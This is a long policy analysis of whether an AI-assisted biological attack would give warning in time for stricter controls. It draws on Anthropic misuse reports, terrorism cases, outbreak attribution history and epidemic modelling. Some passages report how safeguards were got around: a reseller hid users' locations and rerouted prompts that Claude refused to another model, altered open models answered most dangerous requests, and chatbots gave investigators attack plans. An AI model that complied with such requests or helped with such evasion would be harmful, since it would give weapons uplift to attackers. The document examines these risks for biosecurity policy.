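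When the Journal's report appeared, no federal law or executive order required AI companies to report users who asked how to injure or kill people. Under a reporting duty, police would have received the ricin exchange, along with many false alarms. Multiplying Righetti's population figures by his estimates of willingness gives about five people a year, worldwide, who would spend at least a month trying to make an epidemic virus with AI help. This assumes that people who could not succeed are as willing to try as those who could. If a company reported 500 users a year and all five were among them, 99% of the reports would concern other people. Many of those people might still interest the police, because wanting to poison someone is much more common than wanting to start an epidemic.

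Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, proposes limiting both false alarms and intrusion by having companies log certain signals, such as a cluster of questions about toxins in one session, instead of monitoring whole transcripts. Companies would set clear thresholds for a closer look.

Companies cannot rely on refusals alone. On 18 November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. The plans included bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. Testing whether any of the companies noticed such investigators and reported them would be more useful for early warning.

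### Five research projects on Claude

The intent of someone who asks for ricin and talks about killing their parents is easy to understand. The five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 are much harder to judge, because the users were working scientists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company does not claim the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

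In one case, in May 2026, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application was for research at a military institute that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. The platform hid its customers' locations, used a service that kept no record of their conversations, and sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the networks that the platform relied on, and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days, and the research continued.

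Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this person to two of its weakest, which mostly gave clerical help with planning and data analysis. Anthropic could tell from the conversations that the researcher's laboratory probably had samples of the virus.

The filters did not stop the work in the other three cases. A customer of a different reseller used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a whole grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The filter let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two researchers worked on toxins, one to develop painkillers and other medicines from venoms, the other as part of a national research programme. The second asked Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in progress reports.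 The filter blocked little of this research on new compounds because Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic banned both researchers' accounts for using Claude from countries where it is not available.

Anthropic could not tell legitimate from hostile research because the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. Studying which mutations help a virus spread may help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early, but it also produces knowledge an attacker could use. More data would not always show what research is for. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research, so even their private conversations might not have revealed the programme's purpose.

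Anthropic also observes that users who openly state a malicious purpose are often not very sophisticated. Chat records are therefore most likely to expose people who would probably fail anyway, while a competent biologist with a plausible project is hard to tell apart from other biologists. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

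Outsiders cannot check this account because Anthropic withholds the details, and it supports the company's case for offering advanced biology only to users it has vetted. It also concerns state-backed laboratories, which are a different threat from a lone attacker. The banned reseller's quick return is the most relevant detail for the argument about waiting, because the work continued even though Anthropic had noticed the activity, understood enough to be alarmed and acted on it.

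### Models that run on a private computer

Anthropic could investigate only because at least some of the activity passed through its service. When someone runs an open-weight model privately, no company receives the questions, so none can flag them, ban the user or give the police a log. The website that distributed the model may have a record of the download, but people often download these models for ordinary reasons.

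Another case in Anthropic's September report, unrelated to biology, shows the limits of banning an account. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's use of Claude for design work, but the finished system was already in operation and used models that ran locally, so the ban had no effect on it.

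Refusals offer little protection here, as the exercise with Llama 2 showed in 2023. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against extremist use of the internet, later found that two altered open models complied with 89% and 100% of dangerous requests, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that in the group's next round of tests, one altered copy that answered an extremist's request was small enough to run on a phone, and a self-described Nazi was selling access to another.

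These tests measured whether a model would answer, not whether its advice on biology would work. A model small enough to run on a phone probably knows much less than the largest hosted ones, so for now an attacker who wants privacy may have to accept worse help. Pearl guesses that uncensored versions of today's strongest models could be about two years away. If so, attackers would then be able to get good advice in private.

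Police may still find the model and the conversations if they seize the computer before its owner deletes them. Deletion matters less with a hosted model. A North Carolina man who accuses his wife of planning to poison him with ChatGPT's help claims to have found a note in her handwriting reminding her to clear her conversations and log out. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI was still able to give investigators information. If she had used a model on her own laptop, investigators could not have turned to a company for that information.

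### Purchases and places to work

An attacker still needs materials and a place to work, whichever AI model they use. Alexe notes that intelligence agencies have traditionally watched for unusual purchases, suspicious laboratory activity, the movements of trained people and attempts to obtain specialised equipment. AI hides some of the early learning, but these later steps remain visible.

Such purchases are hard to spot, however. Synthetic DNA is the most obvious item to check, and governments are tightening the rules on who may sell it and to whom. Righetti found that most other laboratory equipment is lightly controlled because it has so many ordinary uses. Many of the specialists he interviewed thought that practical obstacles, such as obtaining supplies and avoiding the police, were much easier to overcome than the laboratory work. Trained biologists, the people most able to build a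 virus, also have a ready explanation for buying laboratory supplies, so their purchases look the least suspicious.

Officials have sometimes found dangerous materials by luck, and the number of cases they have missed is unknown. They discovered an illegal biological laboratory in Reedley, California, through a breach of building regulations, and Righetti stresses that they had not known it was a laboratory. In Ohio in 2011, a coffee can of ricin turned up in a house that its owner had lost to foreclosure. According to CNN, he admitted making the poison ten years earlier.

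### Plots that used a chatbot

Most of the known attackers who used AI wanted help with conventional weapons. ICCT studied twelve violent plots in Europe and North America in which chatbots gave operational help, excluding propaganda. It also cites the August 2026 arrest of a teenager in Montreal suspected of planning a school attack. Police allege the teenager may have used AI in the planning but have released few details. Any such collection will tend to miss plotters who used a private model and deleted it.

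Tech Against Terrorism has identified 30 cases of AI assistance, with a combined death toll above 70, so several involved attacks that nobody stopped. One was the car bomb that killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. A member of the group behind it had researched explosives with ChatGPT and YouTube. In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The public learned of his chats only after the attack, when federal authorities disclosed that he had asked an AI program about explosives, as NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reports.

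Toxin investigations are rarer, but chatbots feature in at least two from 2025. The more serious is the ricin plot in the Indian state of Gujarat. The main suspect, a doctor, had allegedly turned his apartment into a makeshift laboratory and was taking direction from a member of Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and the surrounding region. The group allegedly planned to poison water supplies and food. It was also smuggling weapons across the border by drone and scouting political and religious targets. When the police intervened in November 2025, the doctor had not managed to isolate any ricin.

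The claim that he used a chatbot to look for chemicals and suppliers comes from a single assessment by the firm Indago Technologies, which reported that he also used ordinary search engines. Alexe's account of the case does not mention a tip from a chatbot company. Much else about the plot could have drawn attention, including accomplices, a handler abroad and smuggled weapons, but a lone attacker with an open-weight model would have had none of these.

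The other is the North Carolina case. Police arrested the wife in October 2025, and The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs* reports an officer's claim that she had asked ChatGPT about ricin and two poisonous plants as well as prescription drugs. The husband says he found the note, which may have been a warning, months after he had been violently ill for an unknown reason. In a third case, a US grand jury indicted an Ohio man in 2026 for possessing ricin, and WHIO-TV's *Ohio man with prior terrorism conviction accused of possessing deadly toxin* (2026) does not mention a chatbot. He already had a conviction for plotting to blow up a bridge.

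The Gujarat arrests were a success for the police, but like other ricin cases, they give officials little reason to restrict what is needed to build a virus. They are also weak evidence for limiting models, since the doctor could have found much the same information with a search engine. The plot resembles many earlier failures. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, mostly because the poison was crude.

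Foiled attempts to make a virus would be much more informative, and there might be more of them than the record so far suggests. At five attempts a year and Righetti's implied rate of one release every twenty years, there would be about 100 attempts per release. If police discovered only one attempt in twenty, they would still foil a plot about every four years, or five for each release. This is probably the best argument for expecting a warning before anyone is harmed.

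But this depends on the failures staying common. Without AI help, the same calculation gives roughly 300 attempts per release, so the help in Righetti's scenario would remove about two thirds of the chances to catch someone. Police would also tend to catch the careless people, and some arrests would never become public.

An organisation can also use chatbots for years before outsiders learn much about it. Since 2023, members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram have used major chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to improve their bombs and tactics. A detailed public account appeared about three years later, after the Cambridge researcher Antonia Jülich interviewed 27 former members. The group's use of AI has stayed conventional, but some former members told her that the group had previously considered weapons that could kill large numbers of people, according to The Decoder's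 *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

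## Recognising an attack as deliberate and as AI-assisted

When nobody stops a plot, the warning has to come from the attack itself. Doctors or officials have to notice that something unusual happened, and investigators have to establish that someone caused it on purpose. To learn anything about AI from the attack, they also have to find out whether a model helped.

How much investigators need to find out depends on the control. Proof of a deliberate attack would be enough to justify stricter screening of DNA orders, because screening works the same way whether the customer learned from a chatbot or a textbook. Restrictions on AI models are harder to justify without evidence that a model helped. Suppose, for illustration, that AI-assisted attackers release contagious agents that die out. If people notice 70% of these releases, prove intent in half of those, and find the AI help in half of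 the proven cases, about 35% of the releases would support stricter biological controls and about 18% would support limits on models. If there were no smaller attacks to learn from and every such finding led to action, the earlier formula would give a 42% chance that catastrophe comes before stricter biological controls and a 59% chance that it comes before limits on models.

No AI-assisted attack is known, so the best evidence on how long it takes to notice an attack and establish that it was deliberate comes from older cases.

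### The Oregon poisonings

In September and October 1984, 751 people in and around The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, fell ill with salmonella after eating at local restaurants. Members of a commune led by the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had contaminated the food. They were testing a plan to make residents too ill to vote in a county election that November.

Health officials noticed the outbreak within days. They considered sabotage but thought it unlikely, partly because nobody had claimed responsibility and they could see no motive. They blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers instead. An Oregon congressman, James Weaver, accused the commune in February 1985 but had no proof. About a year after the outbreak, in September 1985, Rajneesh publicly accused his former aides of the poisoning, and investigators then found a matching strain in the commune's laboratory.

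In an earlier, smaller attack in late August 1984, two county officials fell ill after drinking water on a visit to the commune, and one needed hospital treatment. Investigators established only after the restaurant poisonings that the officials had been poisoned deliberately.

Epidemiologists in Oregon identified the disease and traced it to the restaurants, but they could not establish a motive. Investigators learned the motive because members of the group quarrelled, which could not happen with a lone attacker.

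### Aum Shinrikyo's failed releases

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which later used sarin, ran the most extensive biological weapons programme discovered so far outside a government, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult first tried to release botulinum toxin in April 1990 and tried again in early June 1993, according to *Aum Shinrikyo: once and future threat?* (1999), but neither attempt had any apparent effect.

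The cult's next attempt was much more conspicuous. On 29 June 1993, residents of Kameido, a district of Tokyo, complained of a foul smell, which officials traced to the cult's headquarters. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reports that officials registered 41 complaints on 30 June, some of them about nausea and vomiting, and asked to inspect the building, but the cult refused. On 1 July neighbours saw mist coming from the roof, and another 118 complaints arrived. Officials photographed the mist, then collected and refrigerated some of the fluid. The next day the cult's leader agreed to stop and to vacate the building, which was empty when officials got inside two weeks later.

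The mist contained anthrax bacteria. Officials treated the smell as a nuisance, and nobody tested the fluid for microbes at the time, although people already suspected the cult of abducting former members and critics. Police found evidence of the biological programme only after the cult's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, about 20 months later. The public did not learn what had happened at Kameido until May 1996.

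The fluid stayed in storage until November 1999, when the local authorities agreed after long negotiation to have it tested for pathogens. An American laboratory grew anthrax from it and matched the strain to the one cult members had described in testimony. That year, researchers telephoned 39 medical practices near the building, and none of the doctors reported seeing anthrax or a similar unexplained illness. The nausea in 1993 was not typical of anthrax.

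The record is still incomplete. *Anthrax revisited* (2023) reports that Japanese police and intelligence uncovered only a small fragment of the cult's programme. If officials had tested the fluid in July 1993, police would have had more than a year and a half to act before the subway attack.

### The influenza of 1977

The influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 is a closer match for the most important case, because it was contagious and probably came from human activity. It was an H1N1 virus, a type that had stopped circulating in people in 1957. It appeared in north-eastern China in May 1977 and drew wider attention in the Soviet Union that November.

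An early clue was that almost all the patients were under 25, as *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (2006) recounts. Older people had been exposed to similar viruses before 1957 and still had some immunity. The virus's genes were also nearly identical to those of strains from about 1950. Influenza viruses change constantly as they spread, so one that had been infecting people or animals for 27 years should have had quite different genes. The simplest explanation was that someone had kept the virus in a freezer.

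Scientists had that suspicion early, but *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the laboratory explanation became widely accepted only in 2009–10, more than 30 years after the virus appeared. According to the paper, Chinese and Soviet virologists denied an accident, and Western scientists avoided the subject to protect cooperation during the Cold War.

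Nobody has established what kind of human activity caused the 1977 H1N1 epidemic. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* (2024) favours a laboratory accident or an escape from a vaccine trial. Experts meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) in April 1976 had urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from another H1N1 virus, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006). In *The reemergent 1977 H1N1 strain and the gain-of-function debate*, Rozo and Gronvall (2015) also considered a deliberate release, partly because the Soviet Union had a huge biological weapons programme, but concluded only that the epidemic was "probably not a natural event".

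*The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* (2011) disputes even that. It notes that one of the virus's genes resembled that of a 1947 strain, which suggests some mixing between viruses, and it doubts that a laboratory would have kept silent for 34 years. The second argument is weak. When anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. According to Dhawan and colleagues, Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth 13 years later.

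With modern sequencing, scientists would probably notice a virus like the one from 1977 within weeks. But the sequence would show only that it had been in storage, and scientists would still need evidence from people or records to tell an accident from an attack.

### Acting while the origin of COVID-19 is disputed

COVID-19 was much more visible than a failed attack would be. It killed millions of people, and scientists around the world studied the virus from the first weeks, yet more than six years later they still disagree about where it came from. The WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens considers spread from an animal the best-supported explanation, but it cannot exclude a laboratory accident because it did not receive all the information it requested.

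The US government is also divided. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of Covid-19. Hart, in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article sympathetic to that view, quotes a less certain intelligence memo from January 2025. The CIA had come to think a research-related incident more likely, but with "low confidence", while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured natural contact with an animal. The agencies agree more about intent. According to Al Jazeera, an assessment declassified in 2023 found that none of them believed the virus had been developed as a weapon.

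A severe outbreak is therefore certain to get attention, but its origin may remain unknown. Hospitals and vaccine makers could respond anyway, because the same treatments and vaccines work whatever the origin. Rules meant to prevent the next outbreak do depend on the origin. A government should regulate the wildlife trade if the source was an animal market, and research if it was a laboratory. People who oppose either set of rules can point to the other explanation.

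Governments can still act without an answer. The United States adopted its restrictions on high-risk research in July 2026, while the dispute continued. Roughly, a control is worth imposing if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance that it addresses the true cause. If the control costs a hundredth of that harm, a 2% chance is enough.

By this reasoning, a government that suspected a chatbot had helped with an attack should ask companies to limit what hosted models say about biology without waiting for proof. The companies could lift the limits if the suspicion proved wrong. The same suspicion could justify stopping further releases of an open-weight model, though this would not affect existing copies.

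### Why mild attacks are easy to miss

A failed attack is the most useful warning because it can reveal a supplier, a method or a model before many people die, but it also leaves the least evidence. Doctors find outbreaks by finding patients, and a release that infects nobody produces no patients. If a contagious agent infected three people and then died out, those people might stay at home with what felt like a bad cold, and no laboratory would receive a sample.

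The Kameido attack should have been easier to recognise than most failed attacks. It left photographs, a physical sample and well over a hundred complaints, and the group behind it already had a bad reputation. Bacteriologists in 1993 could have grown anthrax from the fluid, as their successors did six years later. Nobody asked them to because nobody suspected an attack, and better sequencing would not have changed that.

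Supporters of waiting can reply that most terrorists want attention and would announce what they had done. This is a good reason to expect people to recognise many attacks with toxins, but it applies less well to the attackers who matter most. Neither the commune in Oregon nor Aum Shinrikyo claimed responsibility. The commune wanted to influence an election without being caught, and Aum Shinrikyo hoped that its epidemic would start a world war.

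The delays in these cases probably understate the problem. Investigators needed about a year in Oregon and 20 months in Tokyo to find the truth, but failed releases that nobody ever recognised are missing from the record. There is no way to know whether there have been many or none.

### How investigators trace a cause

Attribution usually begins with epidemiology, the study of who fell ill, where and when. If the patients all ate at the same restaurants or lived downwind of the same building, the illness probably had a single source. A disease that appears in an unusual season, place or age group is another clue.

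Dhawan and colleagues tried to identify such clues more systematically. They chose seven well-studied outbreaks from 70 reported laboratory leaks and found 33 recurring signs. Of these, 19 were biological or epidemiological and 14 concerned how institutions and governments behaved. Each outbreak had between 13 and 19 of the 33 signs. They present the signs as reasons to investigate, not as proof. Because they studied no natural outbreaks, they cannot show how often one would look just as suspicious. Their study also concerns accidents, and an attacker may behave differently from a careless laboratory.

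Genetic comparison can narrow the search for an outbreak's source by matching the pathogen to a known strain. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on a farm in southern England. The virus was a 1967 strain that no longer circulated anywhere, but a research institute and a neighbouring vaccine plant at Pirbright both used it. Genetic analysis put the escape between 13 and 26 July. The match narrowed the source to Pirbright, but each facility blamed the other, and it remains uncertain which one was responsible.

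A newer method uses software to look for signs of who altered the DNA. Laboratories prefer certain genetic parts and ways of joining them, and the software can learn to recognise these patterns. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, cites a 2020 competition in which a program correctly identified the laboratory behind 81.9% of engineered plasmids, small rings of DNA routinely used in research.

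That figure is weak evidence of how well the method would work after an attack. The program could name only laboratories whose work was in its training data, which would exclude someone working alone in a rented room. The laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens are also largely absent from public collections, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues estimate that covering them would take 10 to 100 times as much data.

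Even a perfect match identifies a laboratory or a strain, not a person. After the 2001 anthrax letters, American investigators took seven years to name their suspect. Investigators need ordinary police evidence to show who released an agent and why, such as witnesses, purchases, and the contents of phones and computers. In both cult cases, testimony or accusations from insiders established intent, and genetic tests confirmed it afterwards.

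### Evidence that a model helped

Very little of this evidence could show that a chatbot helped. If an attacker rebuilds a known virus, the virus is the same whether he took advice from a chatbot, a textbook or a former colleague. Patients also fall ill in the same way, so epidemiology is no more informative.

Genetic evidence might reveal the use of a different kind of AI, the biological design tools that propose new DNA or protein sequences. A sequence unlike anything in nature would at least give investigators a reason to ask whether such a tool was used. But Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say that methods for spotting signs of laboratory or AI creation are at an early stage, and that it is still unclear whether anyone could trace an agent designed entirely by AI.

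To establish that an attacker used a chatbot, investigators need the conversations. The provider of a hosted model can supply them only if the police know which account to ask about. If the police have only the attacker's computer and find nothing on it, they cannot tell whether he deleted the conversations, used another device or never consulted a model.

Finding a conversation with the model doesn't show how much it helped. The attacker may have received wrong answers, or correct ones he could have found in a library. To measure uplift, investigators would have to know what he would have managed without the model. Even the laboratory trial in Boston could not determine this, and police would have only one attacker and no comparison group.

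After an attack, a company could therefore argue that its model had made no difference, and the Gujarat ricin case suggests that it might be right.

Investigators could partly establish whether a model helped the attacker by putting his questions to the same model again and having specialists judge the answers. This is easier with an open-weight model, because police who seize the attacker's copy can run exactly the model he used, whereas a company may have changed or retired a hosted model by then. A new laboratory trial could also test whether the model helps people with similar training, but in the Boston trial the laboratory work alone took eight weeks.

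If newspapers printed a killer's conversation with a chatbot, public pressure might lead politicians to restrict chatbots quickly, whatever the evidence on uplift. That would support the case for waiting until after an attack to tighten controls, but it depends on someone finding the conversation, which is most likely with a hosted model. Open-weight models are the hardest to control after an attack, and their role in one would also be the hardest to discover.

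### Readiness in 2026

The United States has funded research on tracing pathogens for decades. But the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense recently said, in material listed by Homeland Security News Wire, that the country was "still not fully ready" to determine who was responsible for the next biological attack. The commission added that AI could help with attribution but might also be used to design agents that evade existing methods.

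Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list five capabilities that the country would need and conclude that two do not exist: the ability to recognise biological signatures that match no known pathogen, and a system that quickly combines data from hospitals, farms, police and intelligence agencies. Only parts of a system for detecting known agents exist. Cooperation with other countries, which supplies early samples and data, is getting worse.

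Lack of money is part of the problem. In 2025 the federal health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including $8.9 billion tied to grants that paid for disease monitoring and laboratories. A court ordered the funds restored while a lawsuit continues, but only for the 23 states that sued and Washington, DC. Sherwood-Randall was President Biden's homeland security adviser, so she is not a neutral critic of his successor's cuts. The cuts do not explain the missing technology, which did not exist before them.

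The agencies involved also disagree about how to handle samples, because police want to preserve them as evidence and doctors want to share them widely so that others can develop tests and treatments. No single federal authority oversees the procedures for settling such conflicts. A 2022 American strategy set a goal of characterising a biological threat within a week of obtaining a suitable sample, but this would not show who released it.

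Few international mechanisms exist for investigating a suspected biological attack. The UN Secretary-General has had one for suspected chemical and biological attacks since 1987, but according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, nobody has ever used it for an alleged biological attack.

Radical Numerics, a start-up, says that its AI model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. If independent tests confirm this, investigators could learn much sooner that an agent was engineered. They would still need the attacker's conversations to find out whether a chatbot had advised him.

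### False alarms

People can also see an attack where there was none. In 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins in South-East Asia, based partly on refugees' descriptions of a "yellow rain". The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and other scientists later found that samples of it were largely pollen-filled bee droppings, but the US government never formally withdrew the charge.

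Genetic evidence can also mislead. In 1995 an outbreak of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease that mosquitoes carry between horses and people, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus was almost unchanged from a 1963 strain and matched one that a local laboratory used in diagnostic tests, so many investigators concluded that it had escaped. But between 2000 and 2003 a nearly identical virus caused outbreaks far from any laboratory known to work with it. The investigators reconsidered, although nobody could explain how the virus had changed so little in nature. Much the same reasoning supports the view that the 1977 influenza virus came from a laboratory.

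During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, *From where did the 2009 'swine-origin' influenza A virus (H1N1) emerge?* (2009) raised the possibility that the virus came from a laboratory or a vaccine. It relied partly on the precedent of 1977 and partly on the virus's resemblance to a strain that commercial pig vaccines seemed to contain. Most scientists now think the virus arose naturally in pigs in Mexico.

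False alarms are hard to avoid because natural outbreaks vastly outnumber attacks. If ten of 10,000 unusual outbreaks were deliberate, a test that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of the natural ones would produce about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. Investigators could raise their standard of proof, but they would then miss more real attacks, probably the mild ones first.

Hoaxes are usually easier to disprove when there is something to test. A laboratory can show fairly quickly that a white powder is harmless. It is much harder to disprove a claim that somebody released a virus, or that a chatbot helped him do it, and people can forge chatbot conversations.

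A false alarm about an attack could do some good if it led to compulsory screening of DNA orders, which would work just as well against a real attacker. A mistaken report that AI had helped in an attack might have a worse outcome, because a government could restrict a hosted model that had played no part, leave open-weight models alone, and find it harder to win support for new limits once the mistake became public.

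## How fast a contagious agent spreads, and how fast rules change

Even if people recognise a first attack correctly, new rules help only if they take effect in time. A contagious agent that has begun to spread widely keeps spreading while lawmakers work on those rules.

Early in an outbreak, almost everyone a patient meets can still catch the disease, so the number of people infected doubles at regular intervals:

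N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T)

Suppose that ten people have a virus and the total number of people infected doubles every four days. After 40 days the total has doubled ten times, to about 10,000. After 60 days it has doubled fifteen times, to about 330,000, and about 97% of those infections happened in the last 20 days. At any point in such an outbreak, half of all infections so far are less than four days old, and many of those people do not yet feel ill.

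A doubling time of four days is realistic. *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province* (Pekar, Worobey and colleagues, 2021) simulated the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and got a median doubling time of 4.1 days, which matched the growth in Wuhan before the authorities restricted movement.

The formula becomes inaccurate as an outbreak grows. After 120 days it would give more than ten billion infections, which is more than the world's population. Growth slows well before that because more of the people patients meet are already immune, people stay at home, and governments impose restrictions. The formula is also inaccurate at the very beginning, when so few people are infected that whether the outbreak continues depends on luck.

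### How long a new rule takes

A developer can tighten a hosted model's filters within hours, before the number of infections has doubled. Governments are much slower. In May 2025, an American executive order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise the policy on high-risk biological research. The office missed the deadline, as Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note, and the policy came out in July 2026, about 14 months after the order. Even if the office had met the deadline, infections doubling every four days would have had time to double 30 times.

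Officials wrote that policy without an emergency and would probably move faster during an attack, but they can be slow in an emergency too. The United States detected its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. At the time, hospital and university laboratories could not use their own tests on patients without emergency authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the only authorised test was giving invalid results because of contamination during manufacturing. The FDA relaxed its policy in late February, about five weeks after the first case. An outbreak that doubles every four days grows more than 400-fold in five weeks.

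The FDA only had to loosen its own policy, and laboratories were eager to use the freedom. New restrictions on DNA suppliers or AI companies would usually need agreement from more people, including some who would lose money.

South Korea found its first case on the same day and had much the same testing technology. It also had a procedure for authorising tests in an emergency, and within weeks the government reported about 20,000 tests a day. This is encouraging for people who want to tighten controls later, because it suggests that a government can act quickly if it has already settled who may decide what. But they would have to get that settled before the first attack.

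### Why many outbreaks die out

Many introductions of a contagious disease die out before cases start doubling regularly, because people differ greatly in how many others they infect. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* estimated that about 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of the spread. Most infected people passed the virus to nobody, and an outbreak ends if its first patient infects nobody.

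Epidemiologists calculate the chance of this with a branching model, which follows an outbreak from each patient to the people that patient infects. In the model, R is the average number of people each patient infects, and k describes how much that number varies between patients. A small k means that a few patients cause most of the spread.

Let s be the chance that an outbreak starting with one person dies out by luck. This happens if everyone the first patient infects starts a chain that also dies out. If the patient infects three people, the chance is s × s × s. The patient might infect any number of people, so the model averages over all the possibilities, using a standard statistical distribution for uneven spread (the negative binomial). The result is

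s = (1 + (R/k)(1 − s))^(−k)

Since s appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve the equation is to guess a value for s, calculate the right-hand side, and put the result back in until it stops changing. Reasonable values for early COVID-19 are R = 2.5 and k = 0.1. Starting with s = 0 gives 0.72, the chance that the first patient infects nobody. Putting in 0.72 gives 0.81, which also counts outbreaks that end one generation later. The next result is 0.84, and the values settle at about 0.86. A single introduction therefore has only about a 14% chance of starting a sustained outbreak, even though the average patient infects 2.5 others.

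This result depends heavily on k. *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* cites a review in which estimates of k for the COVID-19 virus ranged from 0.01 to 0.72. The table keeps R at 2.5 and changes only k.

| Spread between people | k | Chance that one introduction dies out |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely uneven (lowest published estimate) | 0.01 | 0.98 |
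| Very uneven | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Moderately uneven (highest published estimate) | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Everyone equally infectious | no limit | 0.11 |

When spread is more uneven, the outbreaks that survive also grow more suddenly. *On the probability of strain invasion in endemic settings* (2019) describes epidemics under these conditions as rarer but more explosive.

Pekar and colleagues reached a broadly similar result by a different method. They simulated the virus passing through a network of people with different numbers of contacts, and 70.3% of introductions died out. The share fell to 53.6% when the virus spread faster and rose to 80.5% when it spread more slowly. When they halved everyone's contacts to represent a rural community, 94.5% died out.

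Pekar and colleagues found that introductions died out more often, 83.7% of the time, in networks without the highly connected people who cause superspreading. This seems to contradict the table, probably because the two calculations hold different things constant. The table keeps R the same, whereas Pekar and colleagues kept the average number of contacts the same. Highly connected people are more likely both to catch a virus and to pass it on, so removing them lowers R.

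A first contagious release could therefore be small. But both calculations start with one infected person. If ten people start separate chains of infection, the chance that all ten die out is 0.86¹⁰, or about 22%. Righetti's 20% take-off estimate mostly reflects doubt about whether a known design could cause an epidemic at all, rather than the odds that an outbreak dies out by chance.

The failed releases in the simulations were also tiny. The typical one infected a single person, half were over by about the eighth day, and none infected more than 44 people. Contagious agents often die out by chance, but usually before anyone could learn from the event, and these are the failed releases that people would be least likely to recognise.

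### How long COVID-19 spread unnoticed

Pekar and colleagues first dated the earliest human infection with SARS-CoV-2 to around 4 November 2019. They later revised this to between late October and early December, after correcting the dates of early cases and removing errors from the genetic data. Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues (2024), in *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence*, used case counts instead of genetic data and estimated 28 November, with a range from 2 November to 9 December. Scientists still dispute where the virus came from, but the two methods give fairly similar dates for when it began to spread.

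Chinese authorities reported the outbreak to the WHO on 31 December 2019. Jijón's central estimate is that the virus had been spreading for 33 days by then, with a range of about three to eight weeks. Pekar and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1,000 people in Wuhan had been infected by the start of 2020.

Infections seem to have grown about sixty-fold over the next three weeks, after officials knew they had a problem. Jijón and colleagues estimate that about 63,400 people had been infected by 19 January, though the comparison with the earlier figure of 1,000 is rough because the two come from different models. The first public statement that the virus was passing between people came on 20 January, and the authorities sealed off Wuhan on 23 January. Faster detection would have helped mainly if people had also acted on it faster.

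The official count was a poor guide to the outbreak's true size. The data include only 3,072 cases with symptoms that began by 19 January, and doctors diagnosed many of those later. Jijón and colleagues assumed that 15% of infections would eventually be detected, but in their simulations only about 5% had been detected by that date. Detecting a case took almost a week on average, and most infections in a fast-growing outbreak are more recent than that.

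In the United States, the virus was probably spreading in several cities by late January, weeks before health authorities acted. It arrived during flu season and caused similar symptoms. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that doctors did not routinely test such patients for influenza, so data from the systems that monitor hospital visits looked normal for winter.

### Looking for viruses in sewage

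Monitoring sewage could reveal an outbreak sooner because it doesn't depend on anyone feeling ill or seeing a doctor. Infected people shed traces of a virus, and one sample can cover a whole community. During the COVID-19 pandemic, these traces appeared in sewage four to seven days before cases rose. Cases double once or twice in that time, so the warning helps hospitals prepare but gives legislatures little extra time to change the rules.

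The American sewage monitoring system covers about 47% of the population and cost the federal government roughly $500 million between 2021 and 2024. Like BioWatch, an older network of air samplers that played no role in detecting COVID-19, it relies mainly on tests for known pathogens, which can miss an unexpected virus.

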